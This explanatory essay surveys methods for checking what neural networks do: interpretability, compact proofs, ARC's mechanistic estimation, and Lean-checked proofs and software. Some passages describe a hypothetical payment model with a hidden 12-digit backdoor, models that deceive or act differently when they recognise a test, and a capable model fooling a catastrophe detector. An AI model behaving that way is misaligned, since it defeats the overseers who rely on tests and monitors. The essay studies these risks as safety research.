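Suppose a network decides whether to approve payments, and a few of its neurons stay at zero unless a request contains a certain 12-digit code, in which case they make the network approve it. Removing these neurons changes nothing on ordinary requests, so a circuit that omits them will get a perfect score for faithfulness when tested on those requests. But an explanation based on that circuit will fail to predict that the network approves any payment request containing the code.

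An average score can hide rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one request in a million, an explanation that ignores the misbehaviour can still account for 99.9999% of requests, but a service with 100 million daily requests would have about 100 failures a day. In theory, cryptography can hide some behaviours even from an examiner who has all the weights.

It is hard to show that a model is not deceptive. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, calls this the problem of proving a negative. Researchers can find evidence of a circuit for deception, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough to rule one out.

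One commenter on the essay proposed getting round this by running only the 99.9% that people understand and leaving out the rest, together with any deception in it. Another objected that no explanation so far seemed to cover more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it dealt with. The 200 neurons found in 2026 do much better by the measure used in that study, but they account for only a single grammatical choice. A separate reply raised the concern that many small rules, each of which makes sense alone, could combine into something nobody expects. Running only the understood part would at least turn a question about the original model into one about a replacement built from parts people can read. So far, though, such replacements have been much less capable than the models they copy.

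### What researchers expect

The best-known case for optimism is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argues that people cannot meaningfully predict or rule out harmful behaviour in AI systems because they do not understand how the systems work inside. Watching what a model does is not enough to detect deception, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is not a reliable way to find terrorists.

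Amodei wants a kind of brain scan for AI models that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would "bet strongly" that it will arrive within 5 to 10 years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He feared that the scan might come too late, because AI as capable as "a country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

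His evidence was recent progress, including the features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, though he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. In another experiment, one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help people who already know there is a flaw to find. People inspecting a new model also need to be able to tell when it has no flaw.

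Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to very reliable safeguards. He now thinks that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests will provide them for superintelligent systems, where "very reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He thinks people who reject behavioural tests because a model could fake its answers should be as strict about errors in their own interpretability tools. He doesn't feel able to forecast a future in which thousands of AI systems do interpretability research and could, for example, inspect every feature in detail, so he makes an exception for it.

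Nanda still recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several, because it may catch what the others miss. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of deceptive replies. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of deceptive replies get past both, but if they miss the same replies, the second detector adds nothing. A probe that reads activations and a program that reads the model's written reasoning use different evidence, so their mistakes may overlap less than those of two programs that read the same text.

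His team has changed its work accordingly. In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reported that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models and would choose problems on which it could measure progress. One of Nanda's examples was Anthropic's work on models that recognise when they are being tested, where simply adding a direction to the activations had worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called himself "a big convert to probes" and described them as simple and boring but effective.

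Hendrycks and Hiscott expect much less from explaining models neuron by neuron. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following individual molecules. They doubt that anyone could compress into a paragraph the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights fill terabytes. If that were possible, they say, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A shorter explanation would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also note that DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, partly because the method was worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

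Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about size is convincing that no short explanation can cover everything a model does, but it doesn't rule out short explanations of particular behaviours, such as the choice between "is" and "are". The argument also counts against their own alternative, representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers using this method look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. They report that it has made models more honest and harder to attack. But a pattern that summarises thousands of neurons also leaves out unusual cases, and researchers would have to compare it with random networks, as with any other finding.

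### Whether evidence can ever be enough

The philosopher Marcus Arvan argued in 2024 that all efforts to verify what a trained network will do are bound to fail. Researchers can make only finitely many observations of a language model's outputs and internal activity. For every well-behaved function that fits those observations, infinitely many others fit them equally well but misbehave later, under conditions nobody has tested. Arvan concludes that misbehaviour is far more probable than good behaviour, however much evidence people collect.

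The argument builds on a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. If that date is still to come, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations alone do not favour the prediction that emeralds first examined after it will be green rather than blue.

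Taken by itself, this reasoning proves too much. It applies equally to bridges, medicines and the sunrise, and people have good reasons to rely on all three. The step from "infinitely many" to "more probable" is also a mistake. Suppose an engineer gives a probability of 0.001/2ⁿ to the hypothesis that a sound bridge will collapse for no reason on day n. There are infinitely many such hypotheses, but their probabilities add up to

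0.0005 + 0.00025 + 0.000125 + … = 0.001.

A fixed network also differs from an emerald because its owner has the complete rule for what it does. No number of tests could show that Bollig's tidy network always returns the larger of its two inputs, but a line of algebra does. A network with fixed weights also cannot change its behaviour on a certain date unless something in its input reveals the date. Arvan's argument therefore depends on the further premise that large models are too complex for anyone to work out their behaviour from that rule, so people have to rely on observation. That is largely true of today's models, but the obstacle is the amount of work required, which could change.

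He is still right that people should be careful about which observations they rely on. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, whereas a bridge carries the same load whether or not an inspector is watching.

### Models that need no explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, people should build models simple enough to read instead of trying to explain black-box models. Rudin argues that an explanation that agrees with a model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and nobody knows which cases those are. If the explanation agreed in every case, people could use it instead of the model.

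One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its formula is secret and may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a list of rules that a computer found in data from Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
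- of any age with more than three previous offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, and anyone can work out its prediction for any defendant in seconds. But roughly a third of its predictions are wrong, so a person can know exactly what the list will predict without knowing what the defendant will do, and a readable rule can still be unfair.

Rudin's approach works best on tables of data where every column means something, such as age or number of offences, but a single pixel or token means little by itself. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to determine whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago. For images, Rudin and colleagues have built networks that explain a classification by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples,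 such as the beak of a known bird. But ordinary layers still calculate how similar two beaks are, so this part of the decision remains opaque.

Nobody has built a readable model that can hold a conversation or write software, so readable models can't replace language models at such tasks. They can still be used for decisions that don't need a language model. Amodei points out, for example, that the law often requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions. A lender could use a language model to answer customers' questions and a short list of rules to decide on loans.

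## Turning explanations into proofs and estimates

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove things about it with less work than running it on every input. For Bollig's tidy network, one line of algebra replaces infinitely many test runs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this also works for trained transformers, whose methods researchers first have to discover. Such proofs also test explanations, because a proof built on a poor explanation will establish very little.

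### Compact proofs

The transformers in this experiment are trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are about 16.8 million (64⁴) possible inputs, few enough for a computer to check them all. The researchers trained 151 of these networks from different random starting weights. Each network has one attention head and no neurons. On average, the networks answer 99.92% of inputs correctly.

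The researchers reverse-engineered one network and then confirmed by measurement that the others work the same way. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. For the input 62, 62, 62, 63, the 63 gets about 53% of the weight and each 62 gets about 16%, so the network outputs 63.

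A proof here guarantees that a network answers at least a certain share of all inputs correctly. It consists of a program that calculates this share from the weights and a mathematical argument that the result never exceeds the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. Proofs range from showing that accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no computation, to checking every input, which gives the exact accuracy.

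Between these extremes, a proof can treat many inputs as a group. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, it is also right on mixtures of them. For the input 5, 20, 40, 12, the simpler inputs contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, as in 5, 5, 40, 12 and 20, 20, 40, 12. Checking only simpler inputs, and assuming the worst-case order of the numbers, cut the work by a factor of about four million.

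The researchers also tried 100 shorter proofs that use more of the explanation, such as the fact that the attention a number gets depends almost entirely on its size. The table shows a few of the 102 strategies.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | about 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Check only simpler inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
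| The same, without the trick described below | about 2 million | 34.9% |
| Replace more of the calculation with cheap approximations | about 2 million | 28.3% |

The shorter proofs established less because they bounded different parts of the network separately and, like interval bounds, ignored how those parts depend on each other. Rearranging a calculation can account for some of this dependence. For example, if y is 0 or 1 and z is between 0 and 1, the separate minimums of −10y and 10y + z add up to −10. Moving 10y into the first part before taking the minimums cancels the y terms and gives the true minimum of the sum, 0. A similar rearrangement raised the proved accuracy from about 35% to 70%, and the researchers knew where to use it because they understood which parts of the network hardly vary.

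The researchers could not remove every error of this kind. The attention scores come from multiplying four tables of weights. The product consists almost entirely of one pattern, the preference for larger numbers, which is roughly 600 times stronger than the next. To avoid multiplying the tables in full, the researchers approximated each one separately. Each approximation left out a small remainder that looked like noise, but a proof has to allow for the worst way the four remainders could combine. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established nothing useful.

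This gap can be large. If 10,000 errors are each +0.001 or −0.001, their total could be as large as 10, but if the signs are random, it is typically about 0.1. To use the smaller figure, a proof must show that the errors mostly cancel out, and there may be no short explanation of why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that such cases are common in neural networks. That would be a serious obstacle to proofs about large models, where these errors can build up over many layers.

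### A test of competing explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, used compact proofs to compare explanations of the same networks. The networks receive two rearrangements of five objects and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Two earlier teams had studied networks with one hidden layer on this task and reached different conclusions about how they work.

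According to the new explanation, such a network learns a set of points that every rearrangement shuffles among themselves. For four objects these can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five they can be five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. As a result, the score of a candidate answer z for the inputs x and y depends only on

x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹,

where ⋆ combines two rearrangements and ⁻¹ means undoing one. This expression amounts to "change nothing" exactly when z is the right answer. A network that fitted the explanation perfectly would therefore treat all pairs alike, and a single run would show whether it was right about all 14,400.

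Real networks match their explanations only approximately. The verifier therefore uses the explanation to build an idealised network, and runs it once to find the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer. It then calculates, for each pair, how much the real network could differ from the ideal. If the lead is 5 and the difference can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must also be right. A false explanation produces an idealised network that is far from the real one, which lowers the proved accuracy but cannot raise it above the true accuracy.

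The researchers trained 100 networks. Their verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and proved nothing for about half. The researchers then inspected the networks and found that 45 did not match their explanation, for instance because some of the necessary neurons were missing. The average proved accuracy among the other 55 was 91.7%.

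A verifier based on one of the earlier explanations gave a proved accuracy of 0% for every network. The team behind that explanation had supported it with interventions on the activations, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network for which the explanation could not be true. A high proved accuracy is therefore better evidence for an explanation than these interventions are. A low one is less informative, because the explanation may be partly right and the proof's bound too loose. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to measure both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

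A threefold saving on a two-second calculation has no practical value in itself, though in theory the saving grows in proportion to the number of possible rearrangements. To achieve it, researchers first had to find a nearly complete explanation of how networks with one hidden layer perform a task that mathematicians understand perfectly, and the explanation still covered only about half of the networks.

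### Giving up certainty

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, concluded from it that strict proof is unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* attributes this to the difficulty, familiar in mathematics, of proving that a pattern is absent. One of its examples is that mathematicians had not proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody had a reason to expect otherwise.

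ARC therefore wants to make the best estimate it can by assuming there is no pattern unless someone has pointed one out. For π, it would treat the digits as random and estimate that a tenth are zeros. For the 10,000 small errors, it would treat their signs as unrelated and expect a total of about 0.1 instead of 10. If someone later finds a pattern, the estimate changes. ARC calls such an argument a heuristic explanation. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote one for the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, and its estimates came much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proofs did.

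The disadvantage of a heuristic explanation is that it can be wrong, and nothing guarantees that the search for patterns was thorough enough. A proof of 70% accuracy, by contrast, remains true whatever anyone discovers later.

Researchers also need a way to tell a good heuristic explanation from a bad one, since they can't use the length and strength of a proof. ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), so a coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit and an event with a probability of one in eight has 3. The score of an explanation is

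surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation,

and lower is better. The surprise of the explanation is roughly the number of yes-or-no facts that had to turn out the right way for it to work.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves each receive all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the output is "true" for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

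| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| The AND and OR gates also match, each AND with an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, the outputs are as surprising as 256 coin tosses that all came up heads. Knowing that the final gate is an OR gate reduces the surprise to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, per input, because an OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs. The pattern of NOT gates alone hardly improves the total. But all the patterns together show that the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half, so the OR of the two is always true. This explanation is also a proof, but an explanation doesn't have to be a proof to be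 scored.

The score discourages explanations that merely restate the facts. A list of all 256 outputs would leave nothing unexplained, but it would take 256 bits to write down, so it would score no better than having no explanation.

### The matching sampling principle

By 2025 ARC had a more concrete target. The usual way to estimate a network's average behaviour is sampling, which means running the network on N random inputs and taking the average. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that an algorithm can always do at least as well by analysing the network, which it calls the matching sampling principle. For every architecture, there should be an algorithm that takes the weights and a suitable explanation of them, and estimates the average as accurately as N runs would, in about the same time. The explanation may be at most a constant number of times as long as the list of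 weights.

The algorithm must be "mechanistic". ARC has not defined this formally, but the main idea is that the algorithm must not assume that untested inputs give the same results as tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis of a network predicts an average output of 0, but 100 test runs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic algorithm can count only the 100 results it has, so if there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, its estimate is 100/2ⁿ. It can answer 1 only if it can explain why the other inputs give 1 too.

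This rule would be far too cautious for most purposes, but ARC wants it because a model might behave well in every test and badly elsewhere. An estimate that never generalises from tests cannot be misled by such a model. The result is a mechanistic estimate, in which a network's average behaviour is estimated from its weights instead of from sample runs.

The explanation doesn't have to make sense to people, since only the algorithm needs to use it. ARC expects that it may be as large and unreadable as the network itself. The explanation must not simply contain the answer, so ARC requires the algorithm to do well on randomly chosen questions about the network while using the same explanation for each.

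ARC supports the principle by arguing that any result too unlikely to be chance must have a reason, which an explanation can include. Suppose a network has 100 true-or-false inputs and outputs 1 for 49% of the possible input combinations, though a rough analysis predicts 50%. Perhaps only the first ten inputs matter, and by accident 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation can then be that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant, and the algorithm can check the 1,024 combinations. This argument is an intuition, not a proof, and it doesn't show how to find the explanation.

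If the principle is true, it would help most with rare events. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, that each holds for one input in a million, and that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them.

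### How the estimate works

In May 2026, ARC published a method that is more efficient than sampling for one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain layered networks like those in Bollig's notes. Every layer has n units, and the weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), as is common before training starts. The inputs are also independent Gaussian numbers, with mean 0 and variance 1. The method estimates the average output of a particular network with known weights over all these inputs.

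In outline, the method has four steps:

1. Write down the distribution of the inputs, which is exactly Gaussian.
2. Calculate how multiplying by the first layer's weights changes the distribution.
3. Calculate approximately how the ReLUs change it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, multiply by the output weights, and read off the mean.

For example, the small network from the account of verifiers computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, and outputs ReLU(a) + ReLU(b). If both inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then a and b are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. Applying a ReLU to a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ gives a mean of σ/√(2π). Here σ is √2, so each ReLU has a mean of about 0.564 and the average output is about 1.128. Estimating this average from 10,000 sample runs would typically give an error of about 0.01.

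In a deeper network, the calculation is no longer exact. A ReLU turns half of a centred bell curve into a spike at zero. The next layer adds up many of these outputs. Sums of many random numbers tend to be close to Gaussian, but the small remaining deviations affect the answer.

The method describes these deviations with cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means of the activations. The second-order ones measure how much each activation varies (its variance) and how strongly each pair varies together (their covariance). Cumulants of third order and above are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the activations are from Gaussian. The user chooses K, the highest order to track. A higher K generally gives a more accurate result in a wide network, but takes more computation.

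Multiplying by the weights changes cumulants according to simple exact rules. For the ReLUs, the method uses a Hermite expansion, which replaces the function with a sum of polynomials chosen to fit well under a bell curve. For example, if two incoming sums are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance c, the covariance of their ReLUs is

c/4 + c²/(4π) + smaller terms.

In a network with 256 units per layer, c is typically around 1/16 for two different units, and leaving out the smaller terms changes the result by less than 0.001%. But the variance of a single unit corresponds to c = 1, where the first two terms give 0.330 and the true value is 0.341. Making the network wider does not reduce this error, so the method uses a separate, more precise calculation when the same unit appears more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, the overall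 error stopped shrinking with width.

To achieve a typical error of ε, sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of roughly n² multiplications each. The best version of the new method saves a factor of n by storing the higher-order cumulants in a compressed form:

- sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε²;
- the new method takes time proportional to n/ε².

The researchers proved this for a fixed number of layers and large n, provided that ε² is at most about 1/n² and does not shrink too fast as n grows. The proof applies to networks that use polynomials in place of ReLUs, and it ignores constant factors, which could be large. Only experiments could show whether the method helps at practical sizes.

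### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer and compared its estimates with the average of about 17 billion sample runs. On networks with four hidden layers, it was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, over a range of seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

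For rare events, the researchers replaced the last ReLUs with switches that output 1 if the incoming sum is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the sum exceeds 3. Their method used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,695. The method's typical error was still under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and the method beat all the alternatives tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

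The most important result for safety is that a network can be trained against a mechanistic estimate. Ordinary training adjusts a network using examples, which may never include a dangerous event if it is rare enough. Training against a mechanistic estimate could reduce the event's probability even if the event never occurred during training. In a first test, a small network trained this way learned to imitate a random one, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

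The advantage disappears quickly as networks get deeper. At the same width, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to fourth order. Although the algorithms can need less arithmetic than sampling, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that they often take longer to run, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

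To find better methods for deep networks, ARC started a public contest with the company AIcrowd. The warm-up round used networks with eight layers of 256 units. In June, AIcrowd raised the number of layers to 32 (*Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). For the last round, it set 16 layers of 1,024 units and a deadline of 17 October (*Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). Contestants may use any method, including sampling. Many of the best ideas may remain private. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey by a participant, cites a contestant who scanned 1,405 graded entries and found 864 that beat their own, nearly all without a published description.

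### What trained networks would need

All of these results concern untrained networks with random weights. Their higher-order cumulants are small, but training can arrange the weights to make them large. The network in the earlier example that approves any payment request containing a certain 12-digit code responds to all twelve digits at once. A method that tracks how at most four activations vary together could easily miss that response.

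ARC plans to give the algorithm extra information, called advice, about the deviations that matter in a particular network. A second program would track the training and update the advice at every step. One reason to track training is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If something were hidden in a network's weights this way, nobody could find it by inspecting the finished network, but someone who had recorded how the weights arose might still be able to explain the weights.

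The advice might be a new probability distribution, more structured than a bell curve, from which the trained weights look like a typical sample. This would turn the problem back into one about random networks. ARC doubts that the idea works exactly as stated. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on networks with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained, but it had not solved even that case. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

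Two further problems would remain even for a well-understood network. First, real inputs don't follow a neat formula, and nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask it for homework help. Winer proposes learning about the inputs from samples but still analysing the model mechanistically, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, whereas nothing has shaped the world to fool them. Second, the plan needs an exact definition of a catastrophe. ARC suggests using a detector built from language models to judge each output, but acknowledges that a more capable model could learn to fool it.

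ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, calls it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. The results on the difficulty of finding small circuits do not settle the second assumption, because they apply when only the finished network is available, while ARC's program would also have access to the training.

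Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan fails, there is a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months. Christiano also says that nobody can currently predict how many problems in a random set of mathematics problems GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, will solve by analysing its weights, though anyone can find out by testing it on them.

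## Proving things about outputs and surroundings instead

Once a language model has written a mathematical proof, anyone can check the proof without knowing how the model found it. Some researchers want to apply this approach to everything a powerful AI system does. They would let each output take effect only if it came with a proof that it met a specification, and would give up trying to predict the network.

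### Proofs that a program can check

The best-known proof checker is Lean, a programming language in which people and AI models write mathematics. Its kernel, which checks proofs, accepts one only if every step follows from definitions and earlier results by fixed rules of logic. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that this suits language models because their mistakes do no harm, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

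Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a small example. The theorem is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1.

A faulty proof factors the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That product expands to x³ + x² − x − 1, so the kernel would reject the step. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and neither is x + 1 when x is at least −1, which proves the theorem.

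When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to translate the faulty proof into Lean, the model returned a correct proof instead, and Lean accepted it. A successful check shows that the theorem is true, but not that the original written argument was right. Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest one in Lean requires five and rests on a different calculation. The difference doesn't affect the main theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's estimate has to check the paper's proof of it.

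In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) think this way of doing mathematics is a mistake, and in *The Industrialization of Noise* they call the October release "industrial pollution". With Alan Perlis, they argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading it, criticising it and building on it. They now fear that unread proofs will use up the limited attention this process needs. Their argument matters for mathematics, which aims at understanding as well as truth, but it matters less to someone who only needs to know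 that a statement is true, such as an engineer checking that a program cannot crash.

### What the checker leaves to people

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what was intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

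This slip does little harm, because Lean will not accept a proof of a false statement. A slip that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If someone accidentally limited n to multiples of 4, Lean would accept a proof that Fermat could have given in the seventeenth century.

Checking the statement can take a lot of work. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof is one of the longest in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what Axiom's theorem means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it,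 presumably because a garbled version would probably be false.

Lean code sometimes proves less than the paper it accompanies. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not include the paper's main result. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. In December OpenAI published six papers on "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof that one such sphere exists. One is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but the papers also conclude that there are infinitely many.

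### Bugs in the checker

An invalid proof can get past a checker, though Kleppmann thought this "virtually impossible". In July 2026 somebody published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. Openwall (2026), a computer security project, reports that a second, independently written checker accepted it too. A researcher traced the bug three days later.

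Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more of this because AI models are very good at finding such bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that, in response, Lean has come with four additional kernels since October, so users can check a proof with several programs and look for disagreement. Claude wrote one of the new kernels, under close human supervision, and proved it consistent. The proof shows that everything this kernel accepts is true in a certain model built from set theory, so the kernel cannot accept a contradiction.

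That proof relies on the assumptions that set theory is consistent, that the official kernel checked the proof correctly, and that the compiler translated the new kernel into machine code without errors. To reduce the risk of a compiler error, the team made another version in Rust, which has a different compiler. A false proof would now have to get past several programs that are unlikely to share a bug, although the Collatz case shows that two separate checkers can fail together.

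Extra checking is practical for most work. The new kernel checks all of Lean's standard library, about 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds. Very large proofs are harder. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena describes an attempt to compile it that ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough.

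### Software that comes with proofs

The same method works for programs, whose behaviour people can state as theorems. Writing the proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

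The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Claude turned 239 of the tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem is a claim that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs, so testing could never cover them all.

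People can require a program not to crash without knowing what it is for, so one kind of specification was enough for all 123 libraries. That specification doesn't cover whether the programs give the right answers. The proofs are also about a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they hold for a real computer only if it behaves like the model.

de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a proof about what a program computes. An AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that for any data under 1 gigabyte and any compression level,

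decompress(compress(data)) = data.

Ten AI agents did this autonomously, according to kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers*. The theorem guarantees that compression loses no data, but a program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it. A later search found two bugs, neither of which contradicted the proofs. One let an attacker stop the program from working, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software whose correctness every such proof depends on.

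A program can also pass verification with little proved about it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used an existing method to make Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 short programs in Dafny, a language in which programmers can state conditions on a program's output for a verifier to prove. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of those stated no conditions on their output, so the verifier had proved little more than that they would finish without certain errors. Only 1.9% had a condition that referred to a separate specification.

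Vempaty and colleagues then tested a system of their own that requires such a reference in every program. Of the programs it verified, 11% failed hidden tests on one set of exercises and 15% on another. In their example of the problem, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 therefore passes, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

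Loops are often the hardest part of a proof about a program, because they can repeat any number of times. The usual solution is a loop invariant, a fact that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every round. Suppose a loop starts with a = N and b = 0, and keeps subtracting 1 from a and adding 1 to b until a is 0. The invariant is a + b = N. The sum is N at the start and each round leaves it unchanged, so b = N when a reaches 0.

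No method can find a suitable invariant for every program, but a verifier can often check a proposed one quickly. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, let language models propose invariants for C programs and had a verifier check each proposal. Their best set-up solved 431 of 499 problems. The verifier rejects wrong guesses, so they only waste time.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

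In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed basing AI safety on such proofs. They called provably safe systems the only path to controllable human-level AI. Their examples include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a fixed place or for a limited time.

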